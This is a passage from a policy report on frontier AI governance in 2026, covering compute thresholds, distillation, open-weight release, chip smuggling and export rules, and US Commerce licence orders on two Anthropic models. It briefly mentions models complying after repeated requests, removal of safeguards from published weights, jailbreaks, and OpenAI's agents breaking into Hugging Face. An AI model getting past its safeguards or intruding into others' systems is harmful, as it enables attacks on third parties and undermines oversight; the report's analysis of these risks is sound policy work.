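| 60-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 |

A licensing law with a fixed compute threshold therefore also weakens over time. At the sixfold rate, a developer could reproduce the capability without a licence in less than a year.

The calculation assumes, without certainty, that the rate holds for the whole period and applies to the capability in question. Even within the 2024 study, the halving time could be from 5 to 14 months, so the smaller rival could wait between 2.4 and 6.6 years. Some improvements may help only very large training runs. The example also assumes that the rival's budget stays fixed. If the rival could double its compute every year, the combined gain would be sixfold a year instead of threefold and the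 wait would shrink to 2.2 years, which is one reason governments try to control chips.

Epoch AI's data allow a rough check of the table's predictions. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, an estimate Epoch AI labels speculative, and scores 147.4 on Epoch AI's index. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 148.2. The compute needed for that score apparently fell more than eightyfold in under seven months, faster than predicted in any row of the table.

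Better algorithms probably explain only part of this. In the same month as Grok 4, the Chinese company Alibaba released a model that scored 145.8 with about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Even when Grok 4 was new, it used far more compute than its score required. The first developer's compute is therefore a poor guide to how much the second will need, and a government that relies on that figure when withholding chips may gain much less time than it expects.

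### Learning from the holder's own answers

In distillation, a developer trains a model on another model's outputs to give it some of the same abilities. The original weights never leave the holder's machines. A company that sells hosted access also sells the outputs used for distillation, and it will not notice the distillation if it guards only its weight files.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. It said they had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI had complained to a House committee about DeepSeek earlier that month. Anthropic competes with these developers, and outsiders cannot check its figures. The number of exchanges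 also does not show how much a model learned from them.

The US government still took the issue seriously. After Kimi K3's release, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent floated sanctions over distillation, according to Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*.

People who study these models disagree about how much distillation explains their abilities. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an analysis in a newsletter on open models, argues that the simplest explanation for that model's strength is that Z.ai is very good at its work. The company was founded in 2019, and its line of models goes back to 2021, further than almost any other. A headline in The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at hacking. That would make sense if American companies filter out most answers about attacks, since a student model can learn only from the teacher's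 answers. But Moonshot may just have spent less effort on hacking, so this case doesn't settle the disagreement.

If open-weight developers catch up mainly through distillation, the holder of a leading model can lengthen its lead by checking who its customers are, watching for bulk collection of outputs, or keeping its best model off the market. These measures gain very little time and inconvenience honest customers if the developers rely mainly on skill and published research. A capable model that the public could never query would provide better evidence. If open-weight developers matched it as quickly as they match other models, distillation could not be the main reason for their speed.

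A licence could require some of these measures. If only one company checks its customers strictly, it may lose them to a competitor with looser checks, and a rival can then distil the competitor's model.

### What a few months are worth

Even a short lead can be valuable if the holder uses it to prepare. In hacking, companies can find and repair flaws in their software with the same skill attackers use to find them. AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before others get similar tools without safeguards.

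In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected companies early use of Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, an article from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, relays a summary of a paper on the results. The paper compares 13 large American firms in the project with 267 Chinese technology firms, which could not join. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws, with the project adding roughly 36 a month per firm to a baseline of 29. The number found by the firms' own security staff rose eightfold, to 32 a month.

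The true effect may be smaller. Anthropic chose the participants, and firms like Apple and Microsoft differ from the comparison group in many ways. The gain was about 40 percent relative to 26 large firms outside China. The paper also counts disclosed flaws rather than repaired ones.

Security fixes take time to reach users, and publishing one can reveal the flaw it repairs. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A lead therefore has to last long enough for companies to write fixes and for users to install them. A browser can update itself within days, but a hospital with old equipment may need much longer than any lag measured so far.

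Price is another limit on the lead. Mediafax also describes a test by Vals, an AI evaluation company, in which models attacked two simulated company networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73 percent. In the harder network, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model met 21. But each attempt cost $2 or $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with DeepSeek.

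The reply that months matter is therefore persuasive for well-run software companies but weaker elsewhere. If the capability helped someone make a pathogen, defenders would need vaccines, stockpiles or better ventilation, and could do little of that work in a few months.

Keeping one capability exclusive is also different from staying ahead. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November. A company that keeps improving always has something its followers lack, which may satisfy a government that wants a military or commercial advantage. Such a lead does not help a government that fears one specific capability, because followers will reach that capability even if the leader has moved further ahead.

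Project Glasswing found flaws only because Anthropic let other companies use the model. Using a capability lead this way therefore requires decisions about access that a licensing authority would normally make or review.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Once model weights are published, custody cannot be restored, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more requests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it was compared with. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

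The case for restricting publication rests on this irreversibility. A company that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can withdraw the model the same day. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos, who works on AI risk at the non-profit SaferAI, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can.

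Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can go on to stop millions. The Next Web reports that Papadatos considers this overstated. The example is limited evidence for open weights, because a defender with hosted access to a strong closed model might have done the same if the model had not refused the work. Open weights have other uses that are harder to replace. A hospital or ministry can run them without sending its data to anyone, and researchers can examine how they work internally.

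Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly against restriction. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to have AI that a foreign supplier does not control. If rich countries cut off the supply, Gomes expects users to turn to informal channels and to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can audit them. He also points out that users can strip the safeguards from closed models when the company lets them retrain the model. However, the company can stop offering retraining, while nobody can stop users from retraining published weights. Gomes proposes building checks into the chips that run the models, but accepts that older hardware makes this difficult.

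Free weights may not bring independence either. Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that China gives the weights away to sell the technology around them, which leaves the recipient dependent on Chinese suppliers.

An American ban that covered only American developers would have left the more capable open weights online. By Raschka's count, the best American open-weight model in December 2026 was about three months behind the best Chinese one. The voluntary White House framework reportedly does not cover open models.

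China has begun to consider restricting its own developers. The Trivium China Podcast discussed reports in July that the commerce ministry was talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai's Chinese name) about limits on sending model weights abroad. A proposal for new export controls followed in the autumn. In the newspaper column *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing wants the power to stop weights from leaving the country without using it yet. Z.ai has also held back weights voluntarily. Abdullahi reports in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that the company delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it finished safety work.

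Such a delay is temporary custody, and the developer alone decides when it ends. A licence to publish would give that decision to a regulator, who could require tests first. In the United States, a licensing requirement might also be challenged on free-speech grounds, as in the encryption cases of the 1990s. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends that any system for licensing them include free-speech protections.

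## Enforcement record: custody of training compute

To reproduce a frontier model without stealing its weights, a rival needs chips to train its own. A government that cannot stop a capability from spreading might still delay its spread by controlling who has the chips.

### Why chips are easier to hold than weights

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, make the case for governing AI through its hardware. Data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because people can share them without giving anything up. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues credit compute with four properties that help a regulator:

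- It is detectable. Frontier training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
- It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips, and operators can measure and report computing power.
- A small number of companies dominate key steps in its supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

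Inspectors could apply material accountancy to data centres by counting their chips and comparing the results with sales records. A count can reveal a missing chip, but not a copied weights file. Sastry and colleagues examine an international registry of AI chips, among other mechanisms.

They also compare compute with uranium, and the comparison is strongest for enrichment. Uranium ore is common, but turning it into bomb material takes a large industrial plant. Similarly, much AI research is public, but training a frontier model takes a large cluster of chips. Quantity matters in both cases, since a few grams of enriched uranium or a few dozen chips are no cause for alarm.

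The comparison weakens once the product exists. A bomb contains its uranium, but a finished model does not contain the chips that trained it. If a government took the chips back after training, the developer would still have the weights and could run them on far fewer chips. Chips are therefore more like the centrifuges that enrich uranium than the uranium itself.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge several limits and risks of compute controls. Progress in algorithms and hardware weakens the controls over time, and some narrow models could be dangerous without much compute. Controls also give buyers a reason to smuggle chips or build a separate supply chain. Monitoring can expose personal data and trade secrets, and whoever controls the compute gains power over everyone who needs it. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only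 for risks that justify acting in advance.

### Owning, hosting, licensing and building in checks

Owning the chips is one of four ways a government or company can control compute. The owner can decide what the chips do and switch them off. Companies own nearly all the chips that train frontier models.

A data centre operator keeps chips in its building and rents out time on them, often to customers in other countries. The operator knows who has signed the contract and how much compute they use, and it can cut them off. It doesn't always own the chips, since some companies buy their own and install them in somebody else's building.

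A government can also license chip exports, deciding who may ship what to whom and on what terms, without taking custody of the chips. In January 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security moved certain chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The conditions, published in the Federal Register, cap shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must also screen remote users.

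A manufacturer can build checks into a chip or its software that make the chip report its location or require permission to run. Sastry and colleagues discuss designs in which a risky training run could start only if several parties approved it. Such checks would give the seller some custody of a chip after the sale, just as a permissive action link gives a country some custody of a nuclear bomb kept on an ally's base.

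Owning and hosting chips are forms of custody, but the US government does neither for the chips that American companies sell abroad. Built-in checks are at an early stage, so its control over those chips depends almost entirely on licences. In practice, replacing model licensing with control of compute would mean licensing chips.

### Smuggled chips

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models. In November 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Bloomberg that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Senators quoted this claim back to him at a hearing on 3 December 2026, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. At the hearing, he said he believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

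Estimates of how many chips have reached China are very rough. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled there in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

The true number within that range greatly affects how much training the smuggled chips could support. Suppose all the chips were H100s, a widely used Nvidia model, and each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. In one data centre, 140,000 of them could complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a little over 100 days, while 10,000 would take about four years. Smugglers' customers are probably spread over many sites, so the chips would support less large-scale training than these figures suggest, but they could still run models.

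Court cases give firmer numbers for single schemes. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In March 2026 it charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. If the allegations are true, and if a chip with its share of the server costs about $40,000, that scheme moved roughly 60,000 chips.

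Prosecutions may deter other smugglers, but they come after the chips have left, and a conviction in Texas does not stop anyone in China from using them.

### The Megaspeed affair

The largest public investigation concerns Megaspeed International, a data-centre company in Singapore. Megaspeed began in 2023 as the offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company, according to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. Head Topics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia.

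Investigators suspect that some of those chips went to China. Megaspeed denies this and says it complies with US export controls. Mint's *Megaspeed blacklisted by US over alleged Nvidia chip diversion to China* notes that the reports do not establish that any chips were diverted.

Megaspeed is suspected of physically sending chips to China, which would be illegal without a licence. A separate suspicion is that it kept the chips in Malaysia and Indonesia but used them to serve Chinese companies remotely, which was not necessarily illegal. UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a Taiwanese summary of an October 2025 *New York Times* investigation, describes a visit by American officials to a Malaysian data centre run by a Megaspeed subsidiary. The officials found some of the chips still in their boxes and suspected that someone might be about to move them to China, but they had no firm proof.

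Inspection could establish where the chips were on the day of the visit, but not where they would go next. If the chips had been missing, a comparison with import records would have shown it, but only after they were gone.

The government acted slowly, as the timeline in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* shows. The American inquiry began in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and the following month Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, only on 23 November 2026. Sending American technology to a listed company requires a licence, which Commerce will probably refuse.

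By then the case had become a political scandal. Huang had resigned after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that China calls the accusation groundless and that the Justice Department has reached no conclusion about it. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on the day of the listing.

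Before listing Megaspeed, the Commerce Department had added no one to the Entity List since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Senator Pete Ricketts demanded to know why the listing had taken so long. Democrats in Congress opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the investigation.

Nvidia refused to sell to Megaspeed seventeen months before the government listed it, but this is weak evidence for private custody. Nvidia acted only after Commerce had asked for its records, and by then Megaspeed had already bought a great deal. A seller also earns money from every customer it approves. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), Representative Brian Mast, who heard closed-door testimony from Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, said that Nvidia had probably had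 the controls of a company making video game chips. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, denies that Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and says that no company can stop smuggling alone.

Even the listing's legal reach is in dispute. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, points out that the listing omits the usual footnote extending such bans to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The Commerce Department replies that sending any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful, wherever it was made.

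### Location verification

A chip that reported its own position would have made the Megaspeed inquiry easier. One method is to send the chip a message from a trusted server and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most about 1,000 km away by cable. The reply time sets only an upper limit on the distance, because a congested network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The chip also has to prove its identity, usually with a secret key.

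Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is a tool of this kind. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install a program on their servers, which reads data from the hardware and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to judge whether a chip is where it should be. It works with Nvidia's last three generations of data-centre chips, but only the newer two can prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The H100 belongs to the oldest of the three.

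On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence tool, according to Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Nvidia also plans to inspect equipment at customers' sites after delivery. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has sold millions. Nvidia has given no date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalty for refusing.

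As of 4 December 2026, American law did not require location checks on exported chips. The Chip Security Act, which would require them, was close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. One of the other two, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

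The Chip Security Act may turn out weaker than its supporters expect. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives Commerce up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Commerce could choose signals from the chip or settle for periodic audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspectors need to arrive unannounced and that "periodic" does not ensure this.

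The practicality of chip tracking is also disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not confirm his account. A few weeks later it decided to impose Fleet Intelligence on foreign customers, which weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, at least for the simpler forms. Three security companies have backed the bill in a letter to Congress, but they develop tracking technology and would profit from it.

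Location checks can show that a chip has moved, but not who is using it, and they do not stop it from working. They are closer to the seals and cameras in a nuclear plant, which detect tampering, than to the coded lock on a bomb, which prevents unauthorized use.

### The November 2026 rule

A company in Shanghai can rent all the computing power of a chip in Malaysia and use it over the network without importing anything. The chip stays at the location listed in its export papers.

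American rules left this arrangement in doubt for years. In October 2023 Commerce barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not say whether renting counted. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

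Commerce released an interim rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States now needs a licence if they know that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Iran and Russia. A subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

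A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the theoretical peak number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. The rule adds up the TPP of all the chips the listed companies have access to. It treats data centres that share work over a network as one, so dividing the chips among connected buildings does not change the total.

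Under the rule, a chip seller that is aware of a high probability of a prohibited use counts as knowing about it. To show that it lacks this knowledge, the seller has to obtain details of how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre will not or cannot provide these details, the law presumes that the seller knew about a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule gives private companies part of a regulator's work, as the licensing scheme for models would.

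The duty continues after delivery. If a data centre that once served only local customers starts providing Chinese companies with access above the threshold, its operator needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that this can subject chips already installed abroad to a new requirement. Data centres that were providing such access before the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Ordinary export licensing mostly ends at the border, but this provision is meant to govern use, as a model licence would.

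Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that Commerce also wants the rule to cover a customer from an unlisted country that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. On that reading, a company that sells hosted access to a model could trigger this chip rule at sufficient scale.

Commerce exempted computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the rule's introduction seems to contradict this exemption by stating that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

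A separate provision requires a licence for advanced chips sent to five friendly states (Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), whoever will use them, because Commerce sees a higher risk of diversion there. This brings the number of countries with a general licence requirement to about 45, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Commerce will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the United States. It also threatens import restrictions and other measures against countries that tolerate evasion.

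In those five countries, recipients with an American parent company do not need a licence, but their suppliers must report each month what they sent, how much and to whom. If Commerce checks those reports against later counts at the data centres, it will have the beginnings of material accountancy for chips.

The rule does not apply to data centres inside the United States. It also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required a licence to export certain model weights but which Commerce had never enforced. The government has thus extended licensing for compute while removing a general licensing rule for weights.

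### What 12 million TPP can do

The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s exceed the threshold. They would fit in 95 eight-chip servers and draw roughly one megawatt, whereas Commerce told exporters in 2025 guidance to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. A cluster at the threshold would be hard to identify from outside, so enforcement depends more on customer records than on the detectability that Sastry and colleagues describe.

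If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 750 of them perform 3 × 10^17. There are about 3.2 × 10^7 seconds in a year, so the cluster delivers close to 10^25 FLOP a year. The time for a training run is its size divided by that speed:

| Training run | Operations needed | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| The size of xAI's Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | About 53 years |
| The threshold in *Certified Safe* and the FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | About 11 years |
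| The size of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | About 7 months |

The threshold therefore rules out training at the scale of the leading American companies. If the estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute is right, the threshold would not have ruled out that model, which matched Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. These figures exclude the compute Moonshot would also have needed for experiments. Like any fixed compute threshold, this one will block less each year.

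It blocks even less when somebody only wants to run a finished model. Suppose, as before, that a model has a trillion parameters of one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 chips can hold the weights, and 16 leave room for working data. A cluster of 750 could run 46 copies at once, and each copy can serve many users. That is ample capacity for a group that wants to use the model for hacking, though too little for a chatbot with a hundred million customers.

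Commerce says that the rule addresses both training and running advanced models. A lower threshold would do more to control running them, but it would also cover many more ordinary businesses, and Sastry and colleagues advise against controls on small-scale computing. Controlling compute is therefore a poor safeguard if a developer loses control of its weights.

### Doubts about the rule

The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale observes that Commerce had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to regulate rented computing. Congress has not passed that bill. The AI Overwatch Act includes provisions on remote access, which might settle the question if the defence bill passes. Nvidia says it supports legislation to authorise the restrictions.

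Commerce also claims that some of the restrictions already applied under its 2023 rule, which it now reads as having always covered chips in a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half the computing power. It invites companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims about past arrangements "contestable". Companies that relied on the earlier guidance have reason to feel misled. The dispute shows that a licensing regime can also be opaque, since nobody can comply with an interpretation that the authority has not announced. Commerce has not yet explained how it will decide applications under the new rule, beyond saying that it will consider each case.

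Opponents of chip controls object more broadly that buyers will turn to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article by a former member of Congress, says that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. The article argues that the same thing is happening with chips, citing the Chinese company Huawei's shipments of 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

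The satellite case is a fair warning, but Huawei's figures are weaker evidence. Beijing has promoted domestic chips for its own reasons, and a count of chips does not show how much computing they deliver. Advanced chips are also harder to make than satellites, because so few companies can supply the machinery. The November rule is meant to use that advantage by making it harder for Chinese designers to have chips made at foreign factories. The third bill attached to the defence package, the Match Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines. If China learns to make enough good chips with its own machines, American export licences will no longer limit how much its developers can train.

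## Case report: the 2026 US controls on frontier models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required the same kind of export licence that applies to shipped chips for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that customers could use only over a network. Anthropic kept custody of the weights throughout, so the case tests what a licence adds when one company already holds the model, and how well that company can carry out the licence's terms.

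### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share one underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing for defensive security work. Some accounts use "Mythos" for both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model from April, but the June order concerned the newer one.

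At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, announced that the company was disabling both models for every customer.

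The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. At least one user kept access for longer. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script got a reply at 9:57 p.m. and an error at 9:59, a little over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

On 26 June Lutnick let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access to them the next day.

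### The legal route

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Most export controls instead describe a class of goods, such as chips above a certain performance, and a company can look up whether its product is covered. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers that Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it demand a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

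The order covered foreigners inside the United States because of the "deemed exports" rule, which treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country. The rule usually comes up when a company hires a foreign engineer to work on something like jet engines. Such a company knows who its engineers are, but Anthropic had to apply the rule to the users of a chatbot.

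The regulation on military intelligence names specific countries, but the order applied equally to Canadians and Russians. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no other department had formally reviewed the order. He said no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. A congressional letter of 18 June, published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), asked whether Commerce had followed the 2018 Act's interagency and public-notice steps before treating the models as an emerging technology.

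No court ruled on the order. Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers in Canada, sued on 23 June. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion ended the case in early July. To win, Legion would have had to show that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, because the 2018 Act exempts export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies.

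### Whether hosted access is an export

When a customer in Paris asks Fable 5 a question, only the question and the answer cross the border. The order's legality depends largely on whether this exchange counts as exporting the model.

Commerce had previously said that remote use of software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the department's website when Commerce wrote to Anthropic. The pending Remote Access Security Act also implied, as it did for rented chips, that Commerce lacked the authority to control remote access.

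Another difficulty is that the 2018 Act defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lutnick's letter did not identify any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Even the AI Diffusion Rule covered model weights but not access to a model.

Commerce has a better argument from the purpose of export controls, which is to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Someone who can query a model that finds unknown software flaws and writes working attacks gets much of what they would get from the weights, at least until the holder cuts off their access. Mayer Brown suggests a narrow reading in which Commerce was concerned only with such outputs. But a licence based on that concern would cover only Fable 5's answers about hacking.

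The objectors have the stronger case under the law as written. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as extending technology-transfer laws to cover mere use of the technology. The November rule on rented computing power has a somewhat stronger legal basis because it concerns physically exported chips.

Whether hosted access is an export matters well beyond Anthropic. If it is not, export law can stop a company from sending its weights abroad but not from selling foreigners access to the model. If it is, any American company that sells AI services over the internet might need licences for its foreign customers and for foreign employees who maintain its systems.

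### Why a partial ban became a total one

Anthropic could obey within hours because it had custody of Fable 5's weights. It runs the model as a hosted service, so it could cut off access for what it described as hundreds of millions of people without asking them to delete anything, and nobody had to search a data centre or seize a server. Meta could not withdraw LLaMA after it leaked, and Commerce cannot recall a chip that has already reached Shanghai.

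But Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and a customer's location or payment card doesn't reveal their citizenship. A hosted service can block whole countries fairly easily, but that would have missed foreigners in the United States. Business accounts are even harder to check, since one account may serve thousands of a company's employees as well as its customers. Anthropic would also have had to lock out its foreign staff, who may have included people it needed to repair the safeguards.

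So Americans lost access to the models too, although export law gave Commerce no reason to restrict their access. Project Glasswing's partners lost a tool they were using to find flaws in their own software. The loss also affected allied governments.

Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the model. A criminal in Ohio can use a jailbreak as easily as one in Moscow, and a foreign intelligence officer can use an American's account. Commerce based the restriction on nationality because export law concerns foreigners. Under a domestic licensing law, a regulator could have told Anthropic to suspend security-related requests for everyone while it fixed the problem, and customers could have kept using Fable 5 for other work.

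The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by listing organisations instead of sorting individuals. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Anthropic's own foreign staff were exempt too. Anthropic can open accounts for a list of organisations, and each organisation already knows who works for it. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) puts the number of organisations with approved access at roughly 100.

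This worked for a specialised tool with few users, but it would not have worked for Fable 5, which stayed under the full restriction for four more days. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list at any time, so an organisation that relied on Mythos 5 could lose it again even if it had done nothing wrong.

### Was the order justified?

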